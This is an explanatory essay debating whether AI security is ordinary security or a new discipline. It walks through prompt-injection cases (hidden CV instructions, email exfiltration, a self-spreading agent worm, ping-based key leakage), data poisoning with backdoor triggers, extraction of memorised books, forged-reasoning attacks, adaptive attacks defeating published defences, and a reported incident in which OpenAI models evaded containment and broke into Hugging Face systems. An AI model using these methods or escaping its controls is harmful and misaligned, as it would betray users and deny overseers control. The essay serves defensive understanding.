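# Is AI security a new discipline or ordinary security applied to AI?

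## What is in dispute and which attacks it concerns

AI security is the protection of artificial-intelligence systems from people who want to mislead them, extract private data from them or turn them against their own users. Some writers use the term more broadly. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, also includes the use of AI to defend computer networks and the question of whether AI makes cyberattacks easier. The dispute over whether the field is new, however, concerns attacks on AI systems. Security engineers and machine-learning researchers disagree about it, both with each other and among themselves.

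The ordinary-security view is that AI systems are software and are best secured with established security engineering. The new-discipline view is that learned models, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, need their own methods and specialists because they fail in ways that established security cannot repair.

The dispute combines three questions: whether the flaws are new, whether the remedies are new, and whether the field needs its own specialists and institutions. A person can answer yes to one and no to another. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities and smaller firms, traces the basic flaw to the way language models process text, but looks for much of the remedy in principles that operating system designers have used for decades. Someone else might think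 the flaws are old ones in new software and still want a dedicated team, because the existing security staff have never tested a neural network. People who agree that AI security is "just security" may therefore mean different things by it.

### Prompt injection

A language model is a program that continues text. Software splits the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model repeatedly predicts which token is likely to come next. Developers build products on such models by writing instructions in plain language and attaching the text they apply to. A translation service, for example, might write "Translate the following text into French" and add the customer's text after it. The model receives the instruction and the customer's text as one sequence of tokens. The developer can put quotation marks or tags around the customer's text, but these are also tokens in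 the sequence, and nothing forces the model to treat them as a boundary.

Prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction, exploits this joining. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives a good example. A recruiter's system tells a model to score whether a CV meets a job's requirements, then adds each candidate's CV. One candidate's CV contains hidden text that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. A human reader wouldn't notice this text, but the software extracts it with the rest of the CV and joins it all to the recruiter's instructions. The model now has two instructions in its input and may follow the candidate's, in which case the recruiter gets a recommendation they have no particular reason to doubt.

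This injection is indirect because the attacker planted it in material the model read later, rather than typing it into the recruiter's system. The harm depends on what the application can do. A model that only scores CVs can return a wrong score. An agent can do much more harm because it is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as sending email or running code.

People often call jailbreaks prompt injection as well. A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets a model to produce what its maker trained it to refuse. In *Prompt injection*, a running series of blog posts, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) says an attack is prompt injection only if someone has joined trusted and untrusted text. His example of a jailbreak is a user who tries to get napalm recipes by asking for a story like the ones a beloved grandmother told, which contained them. In his example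 of an injection, the user is the victim of a stranger, whose email tells the user's AI assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. The confusion matters because a filter trained to catch the napalm request may well miss the email, since forwarding sales figures is objectionable only because of who asked for it. The two attacks do overlap in practice, because many products put some of their safety rules into the developer's instructions, and an injection that overrides those instructions lifts the rules too.

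### The comparison with SQL injection

Both sides argue from an older attack, SQL injection. Programs use SQL to query databases, and a careless website builds its queries by joining strings, much as the translation service builds its prompts. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) gives an example in which the program takes the text `select * from users where username = '`, adds whatever name the visitor typed, and closes the quotation mark. The database normally looks up that name, but an attacker can type `'; drop table users;` instead. The quotation mark ends the name early, the semicolon ends the query, and the database runs the rest, which the programmer expected to be data, as a new command that deletes the whole table of users.

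Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The programmer writes `select * from users where username = ?` and passes the visitor's text to the database separately. The database treats whatever replaces the question mark as a value, so it searches for a user with the attacker's text as a username and finds none. This works because SQL has a fixed grammar that distinguishes commands from values, which lets the database always separate them mechanically. The protection does not depend on recognising an attack, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording it.

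Security engineers recognised prompt injection at once because it resembles SQL injection. Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) drew the parallel within days of the attack getting its name, which Willison had chosen because of the likeness. In both attacks, the developer's mistake was to combine untrusted text with trusted text, so in that respect the flaw looks old.

For a remedy, Willison first hoped for a model that would accept instructions and data through separate channels, but by April 2023 he thought this extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current designs. David C goes further and calls the comparison dangerous, arguing that a model has no internal distinction between data and instructions for a remedy to enforce. Yet most of the measures he recommends are conventional, such as restricting what the surrounding software can do and keeping good logs. Like others, he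 gives different answers on whether the flaws are new and whether the remedies are.

### Attacks on what a model has learned

The other attacks in the dispute are older than chatbots, and they have less to do with instructions than with learning. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model misreads it. Suppose a network labels photographs. Write x for a photograph, y for its correct label, and loss(x, y) for a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. The attacker looks for a change d that will

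maximise loss(x + d, y), subject to |dᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every pixel value i.

Brightness in a digital image usually runs from 0 to 255, so the limit lets each value move by at most eight steps, about 3 per cent of the range, which a person will hardly notice. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, use this limit as their example of how simple the early problems were to state. An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate d instead of guessing. Training uses calculus to find how the loss responds to each of the model's weights, the numbers it learns, and the same method shows how the loss responds to each pixel. The attacker moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, recalculates and repeats. In a lecture, *On the (In-)Security of Machine Learning*, Carlini (2018) showed a result in which a network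 labelled a picture of a dog as guacamole with 99.99 per cent confidence.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that such small changes are enough mainly because neural networks behave in a largely linear way, adding up weighted inputs. Shifting one pixel value by 3 per cent has almost no effect. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 such values, and if every shift pushes the weighted sum in the same direction, the total change can be large.

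The limit of 8/255 is a laboratory convention. It lets researchers assume that the right answer is unchanged without paying people to check every altered picture. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, called work under such limits a toy game, useful for basic research but mostly irrelevant to practical security, where attackers don't have to keep their changes small.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants material in the training data to change how the trained model behaves. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes an attack on SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. After the filter had trained on the attackers' emails, every word in the dictionary had a higher spam score, so legitimate mail began to look like spam. That attack sabotaged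 the whole filter, but poisoning can also be narrow, as when an attacker plants a backdoor, a trigger phrase or pattern that sets off a chosen behaviour while the model otherwise works normally.

Training-data extraction gets a model to reproduce text it memorised in training. A language model given the opening of a private document it was trained on may continue with that document's next words. Goodfellow gives the example of a language model from which researchers recovered social security numbers. An attacker may also want the model's weights, since anyone with a copy can run the model, but stealing them can be as simple as stealing a file.

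### From spam filters to agents

Most of these ideas began with spam. Spammers misspelled the words that gave them away and padded their messages with words typical of legitimate mail. In 2005 they began putting the message in an attached picture, and when filters began to extract text from pictures, they added visual noise to the pictures. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the research field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get an email past a simple filter and leave it readable. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues asked the general question in "Can machine learning be secure?" and sorted the attacks into those on training and those on the finished model.

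Few people outside this small field took much notice until neural networks became good at recognising images. According to Goodfellow, mistakes were the norm before about 2013, so nobody was interested in another way to cause them. Then *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples". It showed assorted pictures, each altered by an amount the eye could barely detect, all of which a leading network classified as an ostrich. Many altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data. An attacker can therefore prepare an image on their own model and use it against one whose internals they have never seen.

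Biggio and Roli complained that many later papers treated this as the beginning and that new researchers were rediscovering things already known. They are right about the dates, which show that these flaws existed before modern AI. But this supports the ordinary-security view less than one might expect, because a flaw can be twenty years old and still have no established repair.

Prompt injection emerged in 2022. *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*, by the security firm Preamble, records that the company reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May. The public learned of it in September, when Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, abandoned a translation task because the text to translate contained an instruction to do so. Willison named the attack on 12 September. Three days later,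 a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and strangers quickly got it to repeat its instructions and threaten the president.

In those cases the attacker still interacted with the model directly. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) tested attacks that planted instructions in material the model retrieved for someone else. They built mock assistants on OpenAI's models, with simulated tools for search, email, an address book and a memory. In one test, the assistant read an email containing planted instructions and forwarded the same message to contacts in the address book, so the text acted as a computer worm written in English. In another, the planted text made the assistant save part of the attack to its memory. After the researchers reset the assistant, it behaved normally until the user asked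 it to look up the last conversation, which reactivated the attack.

Greshake and colleagues also tested a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read whatever page the user had open in the browser. They hid instructions in a page's code, where a visitor would not see them, and the chatbot tried to coax the user into revealing their real name. They told it to be persuasive without raising suspicion but did not specify how. Bing Chat would end a conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak, but the same kind of text worked when it came from a web page. The injections were less effective against GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' code, and lost much of their effect inside larger programs.

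The attacks were demonstrated on mock-up assistants that could not reach real systems. The paper gives no success rates, so it shows that such attacks were possible but not how often they would work. It also offers evidence for both sides of the dispute. Greshake and colleagues took their categories from an existing classification of cyber threats, and the results of their attacks (data theft, remote control, a worm) would be familiar to any security engineer. But the method of entry was new enough for them to call it "completely uninvestigated".

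Attention has since moved to agents, where an injected instruction can trigger a real action. When OpenAI released Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025, the company's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". *The Devil is in the Context* (November 2026) describes indirect injection as widely considered the foremost security threat to agents. The paper objects to treating it as one threat, because what an attack can do depends on the injected words, the user's task and the surrounding system. The hidden line in the CV only has to make the model judge wrongly, but the email about the sales figures also needs a tool that sends mail. Removing that tool would therefore stop the email attack but not the CV attack.

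## The case that AI security is ordinary security

People who hold the ordinary-security view say prompt injection belongs to a family of flaws older than the personal computer. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier compares it to a flaw in the American telephone network of the 1960s in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, a 2024 essay on his blog Schneier on Security. The network sent its control signals as tones on the same line as voices, so anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into a pay phone, even with a plastic whistle from a cereal box, could call for free. AT&T changed some tones and tried to keep others secret, which stopped particular attacks but left the flaw in place. In the 1980s, a new standard called Signaling System 7 fixed it by moving the control signals to a separate channel.

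Schneier puts SQL injection in the same category, but he doesn't think the fix used for telephones will work for language models, which are useful because the text they read changes what they do. In *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025), he discussed a document that could make ChatGPT search a victim's Google Drive for secret keys and leak them. He wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". Anyone who holds the ordinary-security view therefore has to show that engineers can build safe systems around a model that remains easy to trick.

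Government agencies adopted this view early. In 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) argued that AI is software and must therefore be secure by design, meaning that its makers should build in protection instead of leaving it to customers. Later that year, CISA and the NCSC published joint guidelines for developers of AI systems. Much of the advice would suit any software project, though the agencies also acknowledged that AI has novel vulnerabilities alongside the usual ones.

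### Treating the model as untrusted

Operating systems run programs that nobody has vetted, and they limit the damage by controlling what each program can access. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies this approach to agents. The researchers assume that the model may be mistaken, manipulated or even malicious, and they put the protection outside it, in a reference monitor. The monitor is conventional software that checks each action the agent requests against a written policy and blocks whatever the policy forbids. The researchers don't count an injection as a security violation if it fools the model but the monitor blocks the resulting action.

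In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare the parts of an AI agent to those of an operating system. The model is like an untrusted user, the software that runs the agent is like the kernel (the core of an operating system, which controls access to everything else), and the agent's tools are like the requests that programs make to the kernel. They tested OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine, and three similar agents. All four mixed trusted and untrusted text in one context. They also enforced file permissions at the same level of privilege as the code that handled incoming text, so an attacker who took over that code could also bypass the permissions. Pirch and colleagues conclude that well-known techniques would fix many of the flaws they found, but that some things people want agents to do are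 insecure by design.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* tests the old principles against eleven real attacks. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who co-wrote the paper, found ten of them. The table follows the paper's tally.

| Principle | What it requires | Where attackers broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Sensitive data must not reach untrusted places | All eleven attacks |
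| Least privilege | A component gets only the permissions its task requires | Microsoft Copilot, Devin (two attacks), Cursor, Claude Code, a computer-use agent ("AI ClickFix") |
| Complete mediation | The monitor checks every request | Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek, command-line tools ("Terminal DiLLMa") |
| Tamper resistance | Outsiders cannot alter the parts that enforce security | ChatGPT's memory, Amp |
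| Allowance for human error | Protection survives a user who approves the wrong thing | ChatGPT Operator, a computer-use agent ("AI ClickFix") |

The decisive mistake in the attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was an ordinary error in the list of commands the agent could run without approval. An instruction hidden in a code file tricked the model into reading secret keys from the project's settings and then running ping, a command that checks whether another computer is reachable. Ping first looks up the other computer's name on the internet, so the attacker could put the keys into that name and collect them from the lookup. Claude Code asked for the user's approval before running many commands that could send data out, but its designers had let ping run without it.

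The tally is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any theft of data breaks secure information flow, so we would expect all eleven attacks to appear in that row. The defences the researchers propose are more informative. Amp, a coding agent, could give itself new permissions by editing its own settings file, and locking that file prevents this. For the attack on Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, they recommend sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment) or information flow control, which labels data by origin or sensitivity and restricts where it may go. But they add that building such a mechanism for machine-learning models is still an open problem. The old security principles therefore explain all eleven attacks but offer ready fixes for only some.

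### CaMeL, a plan that untrusted text cannot change

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, the best-known attempt to build the missing mechanism. CaMeL works outside the model, and co-author Florian Tramèr of ETH Zürich explains why in *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled*, an article by his funder, Schmidt Sciences. He says models have become better at telling instructions from data but are still "very, very far from being reliable".

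Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with an example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the name of the document. CaMeL gives the request, and nothing else, to a privileged model, which writes a short program. In simplified form:

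```
notes    = open_notes("last meeting")
title    = reader("Which document does Bob want?", notes)
address  = reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch(title)
send_email(to=address, attach=document)
```

A second, quarantined model does the work of `reader`. It reads the notes and returns the title and the address, but it has no tools, and the privileged model never receives its answers. If the notes contain a planted instruction to forward the user's whole mailbox, the instruction may mislead the quarantined model, but that model cannot forward anything, and the program has no step that forwards the mailbox.

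Willison proposed this division between two models in 2023, and Debenedetti and colleagues later found a flaw in it. An attacker who can write in the notes can't add a step to the program, but can get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Bob's. The program then runs as planned but sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL closes the hole with a custom interpreter, conventional software that runs the program line by line. The interpreter tags each value with its origin and who may read it, and copies those tags to any value derived from it. Since `address` came from the notes, the interpreter treats it as untrusted. Before running the last line, it checks whether the user already trusts the address. If not, the user has to approve the email before it is sent. Like a parameterised query, this works without recognising the attack. In *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt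 Injection Security* (2025), Schneier considered CaMeL an important advance.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks with planted attacks, covering office work, banking, travel and Slack messaging. Their agent completed 77 per cent of the tasks with CaMeL and 84 per cent without it.

CaMeL controls which actions an agent takes and where data goes, but it can't ensure that the quarantined model's answers are true. It should stop the email that asked for the sales figures, but the hidden line in the CV could still produce a high score. Someone also has to write and update the rules. Willison says he still hasn't fully worked out the permission system of Amazon's cloud service after two decades in application security. If the rules require approval too often, users will start approving everything.

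### What the protection costs and where it leaks

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) found that a system of several agents can be insecure even when CaMeL protects each one. In the paper's test system, one agent coordinated the work, another read a database of job applicants and a third sent messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack, but text planted in the database asked it to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent's program pasted the summary, including the planted text, into a sentence addressed to the messaging agent, which treated the whole sentence as its user's request and emailed the data to the outside address.

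Mixing instructions and data in messages between agents repeats the mistake behind SQL injection, and the fix is much the same. In multi-CaMeL, an extended version of CaMeL, each message has separate fields for instructions and data, and the interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction field. Unlike the processing inside a single model, messages between two models pass through conventional software, which can enforce this separation.

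Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Averaged across attempts, the attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. Two older models accounted for most of the successful attacks without CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that this may reflect the attacks in the benchmark more than immunity to adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a particular defence.

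Task success fell by more than in the original AgentDojo results. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL on each agent reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by about three more points. Most failures occurred because the privileged model had to write its plan before seeing any data, so the agent could not add a step if a result unexpectedly called for one.

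This problem is worse for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out in advance what to do in each situation the agent might meet. Their system kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of the leading models. It was also open to an attack they call branch steering, in which the attacker makes an advertisement look like a cookie notice. The plan already includes a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicks the advertisement without departing from its plan. Rules are little help here because what a click does depends on what is under the pointer.

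### Narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can give reliable security guarantees. They recommend limiting what agents can do and describe six designs, of which CaMeL is the most elaborate. In the simplest, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results. A customer-service bot, for example, might only be able to link to the customer's last order or open the page for changing a password. Another design would suit an agent that searches a folder for invoices. A separate model reads each file and can answer only yes or no, so at worst a malicious file is mistaken for an invoice.

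A developer can also consider which powers an agent has together. Willison calls one combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker who wants to steal data by prompt injection generally needs the agent to have all three, so removing one prevents the theft even if the model obeys the attacker. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting from early 2026, restricts external communication. Among other limits, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so a tricked model can't send secrets out in a live request. Many users would find that too restrictive, and OpenAI aimed the setting at people who face unusually high risks.

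### Ordinary flaws around the model

Most of an AI product is ordinary software, and attackers often enter through that part. Cline is an AI coding assistant that developers download from a public registry. In early 2026, its maintainers used a language model to sort bug reports, which anyone could file. Security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an instruction in a report's title could make the model run an outsider's commands. This was the only flaw in the attack chain that required a language model.

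The other flaws were in the build system, which turns source code into a product. The sorting job had permission to run commands, which it did not need. It also shared temporary files with the job that published new versions, so an intruder in the sorting job could tamper with the publishing job and reach its credentials. In February someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline that installed OpenClaw on the computers of people who downloaded it. Ordinary isolation between the two jobs would have confined the injection to the bug reports.

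Even the injection has a conventional counterpart. Build scripts have long been vulnerable when they insert the title of a bug report directly into a command. Developers can fix such a script permanently, just as they can fix a vulnerable database query, but they have no permanent fix for the model that read Cline's bug reports.

Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's products to find weaknesses, reported a similar mixture in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). Manually written prompts and text placed in images often worked, so the testers had little need to calculate adversarial examples. In one video-processing application, the weak point was an outdated component unrelated to AI. The team also found new problems, including models that follow instructions in the documents they retrieve, and harms that a security test would not normally cover, such as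 a chatbot's poor response to a user in distress.

The packages, credentials and build machinery in the supply chain for AI products are ordinary, but the add-ons for agents are less so. OpenClaw users can install "skills" from marketplaces that offer more than a million of them, and Pirch and colleagues report that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones in February 2026. Some skills include programs, which a scanner can examine like any others. But a skill is mainly a plain-language description of how to reach a goal, and the model decides which tools to use as it carries out the task. The same skill can therefore lead to different actions with a different model or task, so reading it isn't enough to predict what it will do. Downloaded weights are even harder to check, because a backdoor learned in training leaves no readable instruction in them.

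### Rules that change with the task

A reference monitor needs a policy, and critics doubt that anyone can supply the right one for a general-purpose agent. An Android app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and the user can approve them at installation. An agent gets a new job with every request, and emailing a contract to an outside address might be required for one task and a theft in the next. Permission to use a tool is also too crude. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes an agent whose permission covered which function it could call in a gym's reservation system, but not whose reservation it could act on.

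Software therefore has to derive the policy from what the user says and keep adjusting it as the work goes on. This is difficult when, for example, a user asks it not to share anything "sensitive", because no formal language defines the word. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that using another language model to translate is not a complete answer, because the part of the system that everything else depends on would then contain an unpredictable component that attackers can also trick.

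Information flow control has a related problem. If a model reads five documents and writes one sentence, the only safe assumption is that the sentence carries the restrictions of all five. After a few such steps, nearly everything carries every restriction, so the agent can send almost nothing.

The researchers concede both points and list them as open problems, but reply that explicit rules are still worth having. People can read the rules, check them against a specification and tighten them without losing existing protection, which retraining a model doesn't guarantee. This is a good reason to put enforcement outside the model, but it doesn't settle what to enforce. The designs of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by giving an agent a fixed purpose, which makes it more like an Android app. The objection therefore applies mainly to the general-purpose assistants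 that AI companies most want to sell.

### Agents that break out

A second objection is that a capable agent will find the flaws in whatever confines it. OpenAI described such a case in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. With no outside attacker directing them, they broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

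*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that OpenAI had applied the old principles incompletely. The models had no direct internet connection, but they could reach a shared service that supplied software packages, and that service could make requests on their behalf. The service also let supposedly isolated agents leave messages for one another. The paper classifies these as failures of complete mediation, least privilege and secure information flow.

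The diagnosis is convincing, though one can say after any escape that a better implementation would have held. That argument would be stronger if someone had built a container that capable agents fail to escape, but there is little evidence that anyone has. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), Schneier quotes a tester who found that an off-the-shelf virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, can't contain a modern agent with hacking skills. A reader's comment under the post quotes the same tester on a trial against Firecracker, a smaller system built with security in mind. The agent crashed the machine but did not escape, though the tester thought it might have with more time. This fits the researchers' advice to keep the enforcing software small, but it is a single trial.

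OpenAI promised to improve containment through stronger isolation and tighter limits on internet access. It also promised stricter requirements on the models' own behaviour and more monitoring of their reasoning.

Better containers would not protect agents from the messages they exchange. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that the agents in the July incident changed one another's behaviour from inside separate sandboxes. He argues that if email, Slack or shared documents took the place of the package service, personal agents belonging to different people could spread an attack like a worm. Multi-CaMeL's separate data field is designed for this danger, but it works only if both ends of the conversation use the same interpreter or ones that follow the same rules, and an email from a stranger's agent arrives with no trustworthy tags.

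## The case that learned systems need a discipline of their own

Containment limits what a fooled model can do, but people who hold the new-discipline view ask why the model is so easy to fool and why nobody has repaired it. An engineer who finds an SQL injection flaw can replace the faulty line of code and check the result against a specification. When a model obeys an instruction hidden in a CV, the engineer has no faulty line to replace, because the behaviour comes from billions of weights and no single one is the mistake. The model's makers also have no complete specification to check a repair against, because people train models to do jobs they can't write rules for.

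### How good an attack has to be

In *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, a talk from his time at Google, Carlini showed how far machine learning lags behind the rest of security. He used computer scientist David Evans's comparison of attack success rates, meaning the chance that an attack works.

| Field | Chance the designers promise | Chance at which experts call it broken |
|---|---|---|
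| Cryptography | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁷ |
| Systems security | 2⁻³² (about one in four billion) | 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million) |
| Machine learning | 2⁻¹ (one in two) | 2⁰ (every time) |

Cryptographers consider a cipher broken if an attack doubles the chance of success, even when that chance remains negligible. In machine learning, a defence that stopped half of all attacks was good enough to publish. The comparison makes ordinary software look more secure than it is, because intruders break in every day through mistakes that no designer counted when estimating the odds of an attack succeeding. But it does show what level of security researchers in each field have learned to promise.

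Carlini, Tramèr and two colleagues tested thirteen defences against adversarial examples that had appeared at leading conferences between 2018 and 2020. They broke all thirteen, mostly with known attacks, and reduced the defended networks' accuracy under attack to roughly zero. Adversarial training and certified defences held up better. Adversarial training trains a network on attacked images with the correct labels, while certified defences come with a proof that no change to the input below a certain size can change the network's output. Even so, Carlini compared the field to cryptography before the 1940s, when Claude Shannon gave secrecy a mathematical definition.

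### Why language models made it harder

Rando and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, argue that language models made these problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. "Harmful" text has no formal definition, whereas each picture given to an image classifier has a correct label. Attackers can also write anything, so researchers have no equivalent of the 8/255 limit for comparing defences.

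Without a formula for harm, an attacker can't directly calculate the best attack. Text makes the calculation harder because words, unlike pixel values, can't change by small steps. When the paper appeared in 2025, people still found better attacks than programs did, so defenders had no automatic way to find their worst weaknesses.

Evaluation is less reliable because researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. That judge makes mistakes, and an attack can fool it too. A defence that used the same judge as its filter could get a perfect score by refusing everything the judge flags. Companies also update their models without notice, so a researcher may be unable to repeat last month's experiment.

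Rando and colleagues also discuss objections to their view. Some people say the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real security. Others think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples, because an image classifier must still recognise real guacamole, whereas a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split the forbidden question into harmless-looking parts. A more practical objection is that layers of safeguards may make failures rare enough. They accept that such layers protect users, but worry that outsiders can't properly test systems that are complicated and kept secret.

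They also accept that newer models are harder to attack on average, but they see little progress against the worst attacks. They advise working on small, formally defined problems, since a field that can't solve those has little hope of solving vague ones.

### Twelve defences and attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some put a filter around it and some rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Most of the papers that introduced them had reported attack success rates near zero.

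The team chose an attack for each defence and let it adapt. In one method, a language model writes an injection, the attacker observes how the defended system responds, and the model rewrites the most promising attempts. Another trains the attacking model, rewarding it when an attack comes closer to working.

One defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. Stock attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against it in as few as 1 per cent of cases, but an adaptive search succeeded in more than 95 per cent. One successful injection presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could carry out the user's request.

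MELON, another of the twelve defences, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs. The search beat MELON in 76 per cent of cases without any information about how it works. Given that information, the search succeeded in 95 per cent of cases by adding a note that told any system writing a summary to ignore the planted instructions. Attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve defences. The most resistant filter, PIGuard, failed in 71 per cent of cases.

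Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. The participants beat every challenge. On a selected subset, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the humans collectively succeeded every time.

The attackers had generous computing budgets and could see the confidence scores of the filters they attacked. The experiment therefore shows that these defences can fail, but not how much a criminal would have to spend to break them. None of the twelve defences resembled CaMeL, which Carlini and Tramèr helped to design and which doesn't rely on the model to resist attacks. The paper's conclusion also partly supports the ordinary-security view, because it says that testing such defences is more like computer security, where experts write attacks for one particular target, than like the older research on adversarial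 examples.

### What training leaves in the weights

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others, tested whether larger models are harder to poison. Many researchers had assumed they were, reasoning that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data.

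Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to train the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. One hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 created the backdoor at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text.

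Gibberish output is only a nuisance, and 13 billion weights is small for a modern model. The researchers also found the same pattern with a trigger that switched the model from English to German and, in later training, with one that made a model answer harmful questions it would otherwise refuse. Further training on clean data slowly and unevenly weakened the German backdoor.

Under conventional supply-chain security, developers should accept components only from sources they trust. A developer who trains on the public web accepts text from everyone, and anyone can publish 250 poisoned pages. Ordinary testing may not reveal the poisoning, because the model misbehaves only when somebody enters the trigger.

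Models also retain material that their makers don't want them to reveal. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers prompted four commercial models with the opening of a book and recovered near-verbatim text from them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 didn't need a jailbreak. The largest amount came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though the researchers warn against ranking the models by this, since they usually ran the procedure only once per book. In many cases the output began to diverge from the book after part of the first chapter.

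A company can delete a customer's record from a database and check that it is gone, but it has no comparable operation for a book whose contents are spread across a model's weights. Rando and colleagues note that even if a model stops producing a piece of information, its weights may still contain it.

### Text that sounds trusted

Developers try to show models where each piece of text comes from. They mark the user's request, the model's private reasoning and the results from tools with different tags, and train the model to give each the right authority. When a web page arrives with a tool tag, the model should use it as information but never follow instructions in it.

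Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that how text sounds affects models more than where it comes from. They wrote fake reasoning in the style of a model's private thoughts and put it in a user's message or a web page. Six OpenAI models had complied with at most 4 per cent of harmful requests in a standard test, with or without ordinary jailbreaks. With the forged reasoning, the attack succeeded for about 60 per cent of requests on average. Absurd arguments, for example that the model may explain how to make cocaine because the user is wearing a green shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones. This suggests that the quality of the argument had no effect on the models' responses.

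The researchers then had another model rewrite each forgery to keep the argument but lose the style, which cut the attack success rate from 61 to 10 per cent. These figures are for forged reasoning, so they don't give reason to expect that a change of style would stop most ordinary injections.

Ye and colleagues put identical passages inside different tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which tag surrounded the passage. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, the classifier put the average probability that the model's reasoning was reasoning at 85 per cent. The figure was the same when they put the whole conversation inside user tags. In a separate test of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data using ordinary injections, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the measured confusion was lowest to 70 per cent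 where it was highest.

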